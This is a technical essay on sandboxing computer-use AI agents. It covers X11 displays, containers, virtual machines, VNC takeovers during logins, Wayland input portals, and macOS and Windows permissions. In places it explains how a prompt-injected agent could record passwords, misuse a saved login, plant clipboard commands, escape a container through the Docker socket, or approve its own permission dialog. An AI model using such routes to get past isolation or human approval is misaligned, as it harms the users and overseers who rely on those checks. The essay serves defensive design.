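A container hides more because it gives a group of programs their own view of the file system, the network and other running programs. The person's home directory need not exist inside it. Anthropic's reference implementation puts the virtual display, the applications and the agent's tools in a Docker container. In OpenAI's container recipe, the desktop runs as an ordinary user and cannot reach outside websites, other containers or the host's network. Docker discards the container's files when the container stops, but any screenshots saved on the host remain.

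Those network limits suit an agent that copies invoices into a local spreadsheet. An agent that must use a website needs some network access, and OpenAI recommends using a virtual machine or rules that allow only the sites it needs.

The container protects the person only if all of the agent's tools run inside it. A developer could send clicks to the container while running the command-line tool on the host, in the person's own account. The display would look isolated, but the agent would still have access to the person's files and cookie. OpenAI's example with Daytona, a company that rents out sandboxes, sensibly keeps the loop that calls the model and the secret keys for both services outside the sandbox, while the clicking and typing happen inside.

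### A virtual machine

Containers on one machine share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent's program escape its container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program that takes control of that kernel still has to get through the software that runs the virtual machine.

In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a computer-use agent in virtual machines, each running inside a container. They used virtual machines for isolation, because agents run arbitrary code, and kept the containers because their scheduling system already worked with them. They describe the performance as close to an ordinary machine's, and the system sustained more than 100,000 sandboxes at once. A person running one agent can therefore expect the main demands to be memory, disk space and maintaining a second operating system.

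There are smaller drawbacks too. Xue and colleagues found that virtual machines often mix up keys, and had to correct the keyboard map so that the agent did not type one angle bracket in place of the other. They also installed extra fonts because, without them, document layouts changed and confused the agent.

Several companies sell or publish ready-made desktops for this. BoxLite starts a disposable Linux desktop in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine. E2B rents out Ubuntu desktops in sandboxes. Renting a desktop keeps the agent off the computer with the person's keyboard, but it also puts the invoices on the provider's computer, and OpenAI notes that the provider has its own data policy.

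Qubes OS builds the person's whole desktop this way. It runs applications in several virtual machines, each with its own dummy X server. The main X server, which handles the real screen, runs in a separate administrative domain, and the virtual machines cannot connect to it through the X protocol. The Invisible Things describes a test in which a standard diagnostic program showed every key pressed for other programs in the same virtual machine, but none pressed for programs in other virtual machines. The person in the invoice example could therefore keep the agent and its spreadsheet in one virtual machine and type the password into a terminal in another. Qubes would not protect the terminal if it were in the agent's virtual machine.

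Anthropic recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. OpenAI considers its container recipe suitable for local experiments on a trusted host, but advises isolated hosts or virtual machines for a service that other people will use. For one person's invoices, a container without access to the person's files is a reasonable choice. A virtual machine is worth the extra trouble if the agent runs code from strangers or opens files that might be malicious.

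### How the two displays become connected again

Most of the ways to undo this separation are conveniences that somebody added on purpose.

A program on the same machine connects to an X server through a socket, a connection point that appears as a file, and then presents the cookie. To show a container's windows on their own desktop, people often pass both the socket and the cookie into the container. The agent then becomes an ordinary trusted client of the person's display, and the container doesn't protect the person's keystrokes. The socket alone may be enough if the server doesn't require a cookie. Boston University warns that some X servers leave access control off by default. Debian's manual says that admitting every program on a listed machine works reasonably well only where everyone trusts everyone or one person uses the machine. That condition no longer holds once an agent runs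 on the machine, even if it is a personal computer.

If the person logs in to the agent's virtual machine through SSH with X forwarding turned on, programs on the virtual machine may be able to connect to the person's display. The person should therefore turn forwarding off for that login.

Each X server has its own clipboard, but remote viewers and virtual machine software often copy text between the two sides automatically. A password that the person copies from a password manager may then reach the agent's display. A misled agent could also place a command on the person's clipboard shortly before the person pastes into a terminal. The agent may still need a clipboard of its own, because Xue and colleagues found that tasks failed until they installed a clipboard utility in their desktop image. It is safer to turn clipboard synchronisation off and move invoices through a shared folder.

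The shared folder should contain only the invoices. If the person shares the whole home directory, the agent also gets the cookie file. OpenAI also warns against giving the container access to Docker's socket. A program that can use that socket can tell Docker to start another container with access to the host's files.

### Typing a password during a takeover

Remote viewing is the easiest leak to overlook because it is part of normal use. A person usually watches a virtual display through a viewer based on VNC, a protocol that sends pictures of the desktop to the viewer and sends keystrokes and clicks back to the display. When the agent reaches a login page, the person takes over and types the password into the viewer.

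The viewer sends each keystroke to a VNC server on the agent's side, which reproduces it, usually through XTEST. The password has then entered the agent's display, where any client can read the keyboard, so a program that a misled agent started an hour earlier could record it. A virtual machine keeps the agent's programs away from the person's desktop, but it does not help here because the person has sent the password to the agent's desktop.

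While the agent is paused for the takeover, it takes no screenshots, so the model isn't shown a username or one-time code. The agent also can't click elsewhere while the user is typing the password. But programs the agent has already started may keep running.

If the person logs in on a fresh desktop before the agent has run anything, the agent has left no program running that could record the password. The agent then takes over a browser that is already logged in. It can still act as the person on that site, and if it can read the browser's files, it may be able to copy the login cookies, which websites use to recognise a logged-in user (these are unrelated to X's magic cookies). But it does not learn the password, which the person may have used elsewhere.

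The person can also take over by accident if they click on the viewer's window and then type something meant for another program. Many viewers have a view-only mode that sends no input, and the person can leave it on until they need to take over.

The viewer also needs protection. The one in OpenAI's practice exercise accepts connections only from the same machine but has no password, so other local users can open it and control the desktop. OpenAI restricts the exercise to a trusted machine with one user and tells developers to authenticate each session in a real service. An earlier version of OpenAI's separate container recipe started a VNC server and published its port. The current version does neither, and captures the screen by running a command inside the container. This prevents remote typing, but the person can no longer take over to log in.

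### How current products handle log-ins

The simplest method is to give the model the password. Anthropic tells developers who need Claude to log in to put the username and password in the prompt, and warns that logging in raises the risk from prompt injection. Elsewhere, it advises against giving the model account login information at all. No display setup can hide a password from a model that has it in its prompt, so this method suits only an account created for the agent, with a password used nowhere else.

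Microsoft has the user take over from its Researcher agent to log in. *Introducing Researcher with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (gauravanand, 2025) describes a temporary virtual machine in Microsoft's cloud, assigned to one conversation and cut off from the user's device and the company's internal network. The user takes control through a secure screen-sharing connection. *Researcher Agent with Computer Use in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (futurework.blog, 2025), a user's account of trying the product, reports that the agent takes no screenshots while the user is in control and resumes when the user hands control back. Closing any page that shows a recovery code before handing back control would keep the code out of later screenshots.

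Microsoft's post says user credentials do not persist and never move to or from the sandbox. That can't be literally true of a password typed into a login page there, because the browser that receives it runs inside the sandbox. The post probably means the system does not copy saved credentials from the user's device and keeps none afterwards. Discarding the machine is useful because it also removes any program the agent left running.

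A separate machine can also make logging in harder. A reader commented under the post that their company's policy was to block logins from external devices, so Researcher could not access the dashboards they wanted it to check.

Amazon's AgentCore Browser gives agents a browser in the cloud. LlamaIndex, which makes software for building agents, says that one function pauses automation so that a person can use the browser, and another returns control to the agent. The link for viewing the session expires after five minutes. According to AWS's *Live View* page, each browser session has its own streaming server, which keeps viewers of different sessions separate.

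AWS's *Live view and session replay (console)* lists recordings of completed sessions beside the live ones, and OpenAI's Daytona example saves a video of the whole run. Pausing the agent does not necessarily pause the recorder, so before typing anything secret, the person should find out whether recording continues during a takeover and who can watch the recording.

Users of ChatGPT's cloud browser can complete ordinary logins without taking over the remote browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT pauses at a supported sign-in page and shows the user a secure form, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The username and password bypass the conversation and go directly to the remote browser. The model cannot see them and ChatGPT does not store them, but they still reach the agent's machine.

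The form does not work everywhere. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, it worked on a site with a simple username and password login, but another site asked for a CAPTCHA and the reviewer had to take over the browser.

The reviewer signed in to both sites on an iPhone and was still signed in when using the cloud browser from a Mac. OpenAI confirms that a login carries over to future tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. That saves repeated logins, but if the agent encounters a hostile instruction during next week's task, it could be led to misuse this week's login. Microsoft's temporary machines avoid this risk but require the user to log in again. A person who lets an agent into accounting software only once a month has little reason to leave it logged in.

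For agents that developers build themselves, OpenAI says the user must take over for the final step of changing a password. The agent can log in to a site the user asked it to visit without confirming again, if the original request clearly allowed it. OpenAI also counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it to a third party, even before anyone submits the form, so the agent must ask before typing it.

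### Several agents or people on one virtual display

A virtual display protects the person's desktop from the agent, but not the agent's programs from one another. If the invoice agent and the agent that answers customers' emails share one Xvfb display, they share a pointer and an input focus, so the 740 that the invoice agent types may end up in an email. An agent misled by an email can also interfere with the other agent's work, as two untrusted clients can interfere with each other under the SECURITY extension.

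People who share an agent's display have the same trouble. Two colleagues with the viewer open can both type, and each sees what the other's typing puts on the screen. If one logs in to the accounting site, the other can use that login too. If a person types to help while the agent is still working, the two again compete for the keyboard focus.

OpenAI notes that a tool which works through screenshots and simulated input has to be on the same X11 display as the browser it operates. Each agent should therefore be isolated together with the applications it uses. Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes container system, gives each agent its own desktop and can limit the agent's network access. The extra display uses few resources, although a second copy of the browser and the office software uses more.

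If either of two agents might be misled, each needs its own account, container or virtual machine, because agents with separate virtual displays under one account could still read each other's X authentication cookies. Agents that take turns on one desktop also pose a risk, since the first may leave a program running or a website logged in. Starting each task on a new desktop prevents both.

### Inspecting a set-up

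A person can find most of these weaknesses by inspecting the set-up from the agent's side, without attempting an attack. They will not find unknown flaws in the kernel or the virtual machine software this way, but they should be able to answer the following questions.

- Which displays can the agent reach? It should have the socket and cookie for its own display and for no other. The person's X server should require a cookie from every program.
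- Where do the agent's tools run? The command-line and file tools belong inside the same boundary as the tool that clicks and types.
- Which account does the agent use? If it is the person's own account on the same system, a separate display protects against mistakes but not against a misled agent.
- Can the agent use the person's accessibility service? Its programs should have their own D-Bus session.
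- Which files come from the host? The agent should see the invoices, but not the home directory, saved passwords or Docker's socket.
- Does text copied on one side appear on the other? If so, the person should turn clipboard synchronisation off.
- What can the agent reach over the network? The person should check for forwarded X connections and for websites that the task doesn't need.
- Who can open the viewer, and can they type? It should require authentication and stay in view-only mode until someone needs to take over.
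- What happens during a takeover? The agent should pause, and the person should know whether a recording continues and which programs the agent has left running.
- Who else uses the display? Another agent or person there can see and type as much as the first.
- What remains after the task? Programs, files and website logins should disappear unless the person has a reason to keep them.

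## How Wayland, macOS and Windows handle the same problem

A second X server protects the person's typing because the agent has no connection to the server that receives it. Newer window systems try to give some of that protection to programs on the same desktop. Wayland normally gives one program exclusive keyboard input, and macOS offers this as an optional mode. Newer systems can also refuse synthetic input, but the compositor or operating system now mostly makes that decision instead of programs such as xterm.

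### Who receives a keystroke under Wayland

Wayland's compositor does the work of both the X server and the window manager, so it both moves the focus and delivers the keystrokes. It sends them only to the client whose surface, the area of pixels behind a window, has the focus. Hugl's *protocol: improve wl_keyboard focus documentation* states that a compositor must not send key events to an unfocused surface. It may still report modifier keys, so that a program can recognise a click with Ctrl held down.

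Wayland also lacks the indirect routes that weakened Secure Keyboard. According to the project's documentation, clients cannot access one another's surfaces, and the compositor reports changes of state but provides no way to query it, so an agent's tool cannot check which keys are down. The compositor also announces newly copied text only to the client with the keyboard focus. That rule is looser in practice, since KDE's *Going all-in on a Wayland future* (2025), from the project that develops the Plasma desktop, lists wl-paste, a command that prints the clipboard's contents, among the tools that work in its Wayland session.

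Core Wayland has no explicit keyboard grab, so an ordinary client can't lock the user out of the keyboard, but the user also has no equivalent of Secure Keyboard. Wayland provides the privacy that an X grab only seemed to provide, but lacks the grab's protection against misdirected typing.

### From the agent's request to a keystroke

Core Wayland has no request for typing into another client's window. On GNOME and KDE, a program that needs to do this asks the desktop through a portal, a service that gives programs controlled access to resources outside themselves. According to ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal*, portals were designed for sandboxed applications, but any program can use them.

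Programs send synthetic input through a portal called Remote Desktop, even when they run on the same machine. The portal works with libei, a library for emulated input. Hutterer (2020), in *RFC: libei*, proposed the library to make xdotool work under Wayland, along with Synergy, which shares one keyboard and mouse between computers.

Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* documents the requests. An agent's tool that has to type 740 into a spreadsheet goes through these steps:

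1. The tool creates a session with the portal and selects the kinds of device it needs to simulate: keyboard, pointer or touchscreen. If it specifies none, it is asking for all of them. It can ask for screen content in the same session.
2. The tool starts the session, and the portal normally shows a dialog in which the person chooses what to share.
3. The portal tells the tool which devices the person allowed.
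4. The tool requests a connection for emulated input and passes it to libei.
5. The tool sends a press and a release for each digit, and the compositor delivers them to the window that has the focus.

The last step does not remove the focus race. The portal's own keyboard calls specify a key and its state, but not a window. The person can limit a session's screen sharing to a single window, but not its keyboard input.

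On Wayland, permission to send keystrokes does not include permission to read them. Programs such as Synergy use a separate portal, Input Capture, to receive the user's own keystrokes after the pointer crosses the edge of the screen. Emulated input arrives on its own connection, so the compositor can distinguish it from hardware input, but the terminal can't because an ordinary Wayland key event has no field for its origin.

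The permission lasts for one session by default, but it can also last for as long as the program runs or until the person revokes it. For the two longer periods, the portal gives the program a single-use restore token and replaces it each time the program restores the session. GNOME's *Persistent remote desktop sessions* describes how the desktop records the allowed devices and shared screen content in a permission store.

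The dialog only helps if the desktop applies the user's choice. In March 2026, Szczygieł reported in *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked* that KDE issued a restore token even when the user had left the option to restore the session unchecked. KDE fixed this in version 6.6.6.

Some Wayland compositors support protocol extensions that give clients a virtual keyboard, and the person may then see no permission dialog. Linux can also create a virtual keyboard in the kernel through a feature called uinput, which normally requires administrator rights. The compositor receives that input just as it does a physical keyboard's, so a portal doesn't restrict an agent with those rights.

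### X programs under Xwayland

xterm is an X program, and on a Wayland desktop it runs through Xwayland, an X server that is itself a client of the compositor. The X programs in a session normally share one Xwayland server and can do to one another almost everything they could do before. Xwayland receives keystrokes only while one of its windows has the focus. A password typed into a native Wayland terminal is therefore out of reach of an agent's X tool, but a password typed into xterm is not. Someone who moves to Wayland for privacy should change terminals too.

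KDE has an option that lets X programs use global shortcuts. These shortcuts work only if the X program receives some of the keys pressed in other windows, so leaving the option off is safer while an agent's X tool is running.

Secure Keyboard is less reliable under Xwayland. xterm can grab the keyboard inside Xwayland and reverse its colours, but the compositor may still move the focus to a native window and send the keystrokes there. An experimental Wayland protocol lets Xwayland ask the compositor to send all key events to one surface. Compositors that support the protocol must offer it only to Xwayland, but they may ignore the request without an error, keep some keys for themselves, or reroute the keystrokes later. The reversed colours therefore show only that Xwayland accepted the grab.

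XTEST has changed more, because Xwayland doesn't control the real keyboard or pointer and so cannot type on the whole desktop by itself. Fourdan pointed out in *WIP: Xwayland xdg portal* that XTEST would still work between X clients, which was confusing because it worked on some windows and not others. He proposed that Xwayland pass XTEST input through the Remote Desktop portal.

When an X client uses XTEST on GNOME, Xwayland now requests permission from the portal on the client's behalf, the user sees the usual dialog, and the keystrokes then travel through libei. Fourdan (2025), in *Automated testing with XTEST wired to the libEI*, explained this to an Oracle developer whose automated tests had stopped at the prompt. Xwayland leaves the portal route off by default, but GNOME turned it on when starting Xwayland and offered no way to turn it off except by disabling XTEST. Debian's developers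 added support for the route to their Xwayland package in November 2025 (Astone, 2025, *Enable input emulation through XDG Desktop Portal*).

The Oracle developer wanted the permission to last, but Xwayland doesn't support restore tokens. Fourdan saw reason not to add support, since Xwayland holds the permission rather than the test or the agent. Reusing a token would therefore be like giving "full unrestricted access to *any* X11 client". Xwayland instead keeps an approved connection open for a while so that the dialog doesn't appear for every keystroke.

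KDE's version tries to separate the X clients. According to Redondo's *xwayland: Enable xtest libei integration*, Xwayland creates a new session for each client and reuses it if a later client has the same command line, so a person who approves an xdotool command doesn't have to approve it again each time it runs. But a command line is weak proof of identity, because another program can start xdotool with the same one.

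The portal route makes the password safer if the person types it into xterm, but less safe if they type it into a native Wayland terminal. Without the route, any X client can type into xterm through XTEST without a prompt, but can't type into a native terminal. With the route, the client needs approval, after which it can type into either. SendEvent never leaves Xwayland, so xterm's SendEvents setting still works as before.

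### What Wayland prevents an agent driver from doing

Cua, whose driver supports both window systems, rates Wayland as "supported with compositor limits". The main limit is that an ordinary client can't send raw input to a window that is unfocused and covered. On Sway, GNOME and KDE, if the driver tries to type into a background field that doesn't accept text through the accessibility interface, it returns an error, according to Cua's *Troubleshoot*. The support differs a good deal between compositors:

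| Compositor | Cua's rating | Main conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| GNOME | Supported with limits | Needs a Cua helper inside the desktop shell. Portal input works. |
| KDE | Experimental | Cua's helper can only read. The driver refuses raw input aimed at a particular window. |
| Sway | Supported with limits | The tested applications work, but not background input that depends on focus. |
| niri | Supported with limits | No background input. Window capture works only for floating windows. |
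| Hyprland | Experimental | An optional plugin gives agents their own keyboard focus. |

Accessibility actions still work in the background because they involve no input event that the compositor could refuse. Cua's *Linux and Wayland* explains that the driver converts clicks at screen positions into these actions by finding the control at the position the model chose and activating it. In GTK 4, each button contains a label of almost the same size, and activating the label does nothing, so the driver looks for the smallest control that can perform an action.

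The driver also needs each window's position, which Wayland hides from ordinary clients. On GNOME, the helper supplies the positions from inside the compositor. A person who installs the helper gives up some of the isolation the compositor normally provides, although a window's position reveals much less than its contents.

Hyprland's plugin comes closest to solving the focus race. Wayland groups input devices into seats, each with its own pointer and keyboard focus, and the plugin adds two seats for agents. Like the extra pointers and keyboards in X, the added seats let the person and the agent type at the same time if the applications support it. GTK programs accept input from an agent's seat. Qt 6 programs accept background clicks but not background keys, and Chromium-based programs accept input only from the user's seat. The plugin is off by default, and Cua says that general support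 still needs an accepted design for input and permissions.

Cua suggests running applications that don't accept background typing under Xwayland, where XTEST is available. This is reasonable for a spreadsheet if the person types passwords in a native Wayland terminal. If the terminal is xterm, it shares an X server with the spreadsheet.

### How far Linux desktops have left X

By late 2026, the current versions of the two largest Linux desktops no longer offered X sessions. GNOME 50, released on 19 March 2026, removed about 27,540 lines of X11 code, according to *GNOME 50 ends 27 years of X11 baggage* (2026). Ubuntu 26.04 uses GNOME 50. Ubuntu had already made its GNOME sessions Wayland-only in version 25.10 but kept the X.Org server available for other desktops.

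KDE followed on 14 October. Linuxiac's *KDE Plasma 6.8 Released, Drops X11 Sessions After 30 Years of KDE* (2026) reports that Plasma 6.8 has no X11 session but still runs X applications through Xwayland. In June, Edmundson's *EX-11* (2026) reported that over 95% of Plasma 6.6 users were on Wayland. The share was about 76% when users of the much older Plasma 5.27 were included.

X sessions will remain in use for years. KDE planned to support Plasma 6.7's X session into early 2027, and pointed people who need X for longer to AlmaLinux 9, which is supported until 2032. Some other desktops in Ubuntu 26.04 still start an X session by default, according to a forum reply in *Intermittent Desktop Rendering (Conky/GLava/bibisco) & X11 Login Loop*. Agents' virtual displays also often run X, even when the person's desktop uses Wayland. In that case, the person is better protected from the agent than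 the agent's programs are from one another.

### macOS: secure event input and two broad permissions

macOS has a close relative of Secure Keyboard in secure event input. While a program has this mode on, macOS sends keystrokes to the program with the focus and withholds them from other programs that monitor the keyboard. Standard password fields turn it on automatically, and Apple's Terminal has a menu entry for it, Secure Keyboard Entry. Unlike an X grab, the mode does not redirect typing. If the focus moves, the keystrokes follow it. Nor does the mode stop an agent from typing, because it controls who can read keystrokes and not who can send them.

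Text expanders, which watch for an abbreviation and replace it with a longer phrase, stop working while secure event input is on. A program that fails to turn it off can disable them across the whole desktop.

macOS permissions control what an agent's tool can do the rest of the time. Cua's driver needs the Accessibility permission to send input and read other programs' controls, and the Screen Recording permission to take screenshots. The user grants both in System Settings, normally once. macOS ties each grant to a program and its signature, which identifies the program more reliably than Xwayland's comparison of command lines.

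Neither the Accessibility permission nor the Screen Recording permission is limited to the task. A person can't give the driver Accessibility permission for the spreadsheet alone. Refusing Screen Recording keeps the driver from taking screenshots, but the driver can still read text from other programs' controls.

*Inside macOS window internals* (Bonacci, 2026) describes how the driver uses this access to work in the background, sending keystrokes to a program that doesn't have the focus. The agent can type 740 into a spreadsheet while the person types in Terminal, and each program receives only the keystrokes meant for it. GNOME and KDE offer nothing comparable for raw keys, so macOS protects an approved agent better against the focus race, but it also gives the agent more access.

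Bonacci also found that one program, Chrome, discarded synthetic clicks that lacked details macOS normally attaches to real ones. The driver now sends clicks by a different, undocumented route that Chrome accepts. Like xterm's SendEvents setting, Chrome's check can be bypassed by sending input another way. Keystrokes were easier to send because programs accepted any key events that reached them.

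### Windows: privilege levels and a separate agent session

Windows gives each process an integrity level and blocks synthetic input from a process with a lower level to one with a higher level. An agent running with ordinary rights therefore can't type into a terminal that the user opened as administrator. Cua treats this rule as an operating system boundary, and its driver rejects such requests instead of trying to bypass it.

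The rule gives little protection in the invoice example. An agent that the person starts normally has the same level as the spreadsheet and an ordinary terminal, so it can type into both. Starting the agent as administrator would remove even the protection for elevated programs. Microsoft lets assistive software send input to higher levels if its developer has signed it and the user has installed it in a protected folder.

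Microsoft has also described an agent workspace in *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). It is a separate Windows session where the agent uses applications under its own account while the person continues on the ordinary desktop. This is similar to giving the agent its own X display under another account, and Microsoft says it is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common tasks. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the workspace limits how much the agent can see of the person's activity and relies on security boundaries that the company has committed to defend.

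Applications that an agent operates in the workspace run under the agent's separate account, so a log can also distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. Each agent has its own workspace and permissions, so two agents don't share a display.

Agents' file access is much broader than the display arrangement suggests. The preview let agents request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Later preview builds let the user set each agent's access to always allow, ask every time or never allow, but the setting covers all six folders together. An agent that needs a few invoices could therefore see every file in Documents, including a saved list of recovery codes.

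At the end of 2025, the workspace was an experimental preview for Windows Insiders, who test early versions of Windows. It was off by default. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so enabled it for every user of the computer.

Microsoft's later plans extend the same idea to other companies' agents. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Execution Containers, which let developers and administrators set limits that the agent can't change. One type, session isolation, separates an agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. Microsoft says this guards against input injection. But the first release was to support only non-interactive sessions, which suit background programs better than an agent that needs to see and click on a spreadsheet.

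Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Execution Containers became generally available in October. The announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, emphasises limits on files and network destinations. Those limits could stop a misled agent from sending a password elsewhere, but they don't prevent it from typing into the wrong window. Someone choosing a container for a computer-use agent should check that the container also has its own desktop.

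### The cost to automation and accessibility

xdotool's maintainer objects that Wayland removed useful abilities in the name of security and left each desktop to invent its own replacements. *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure* describes how a tool that works with almost any X window manager would need separate code for GNOME, KDE and other compositors just to move or close windows. Typing is hardly simpler, because a single XTEST keystroke passes through Xwayland, a portal and libei before it reaches a program.

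The maintainer also found the prompts confusing. GNOME 48 showed an "Allow remote interaction" prompt when a local command tried to press a key, and showed it again every few minutes. People who don't understand a prompt are likely to approve it just to continue working, which defeats its purpose. The dialog would be clearer if it named the agent and explained that the agent would be able to type into every window.

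GNOME's maintainers built support for lasting permissions, but each program has to request them and save its tokens. KDE's portal at first exempted programs outside a sandbox from the prompt. KDE Connect, which lets a phone control a computer, didn't request lasting permissions and save its tokens, so people had to approve it again at each boot after the developers removed the exemption, according to a KDE bug report. A January 2024 change made the portal return the data for restoring a session even if the program hadn't requested any screens.

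Repeated prompts also lead people to work around them. In Symless' *Plans for Wayland permission dialogs*, a developer describes a tool that answers the dialogs automatically on a remote computer, but warns that nobody should use it because it makes security worse. According to the post, Red Hat engineers including Hutterer are working on better solutions. The tool shows that software can press a button meant to record a person's decision, so an agent that can already operate other programs' controls might be able to approve its own request.

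KDE answers the accessibility objection by saying that its Wayland session generally matches the X11 one. Screen readers, sticky keys and zooming work, and Plasma has added filters for colour blindness. KDE acknowledges that features from third-party applications may be worse in some respects. For automation, it recommends newer tools and scripts that run inside its compositor. These answers work well for people who use only what Plasma provides, but less well for someone whose dictation program worked on any X desktop and now needs a different method on each Wayland desktop.

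The accessibility interface avoids much of this difficulty, so it is also the largest gap in the new arrangement. On a Wayland desktop where the compositor would require a dialog before an agent could press a key, the same agent may be able to fill in a text field or read another program's text through AT-SPI without one. Blocking AT-SPI for everyone would shut out people who use screen readers. Giving the agent a separate account and D-Bus session closes the gap while leaving screen readers working.
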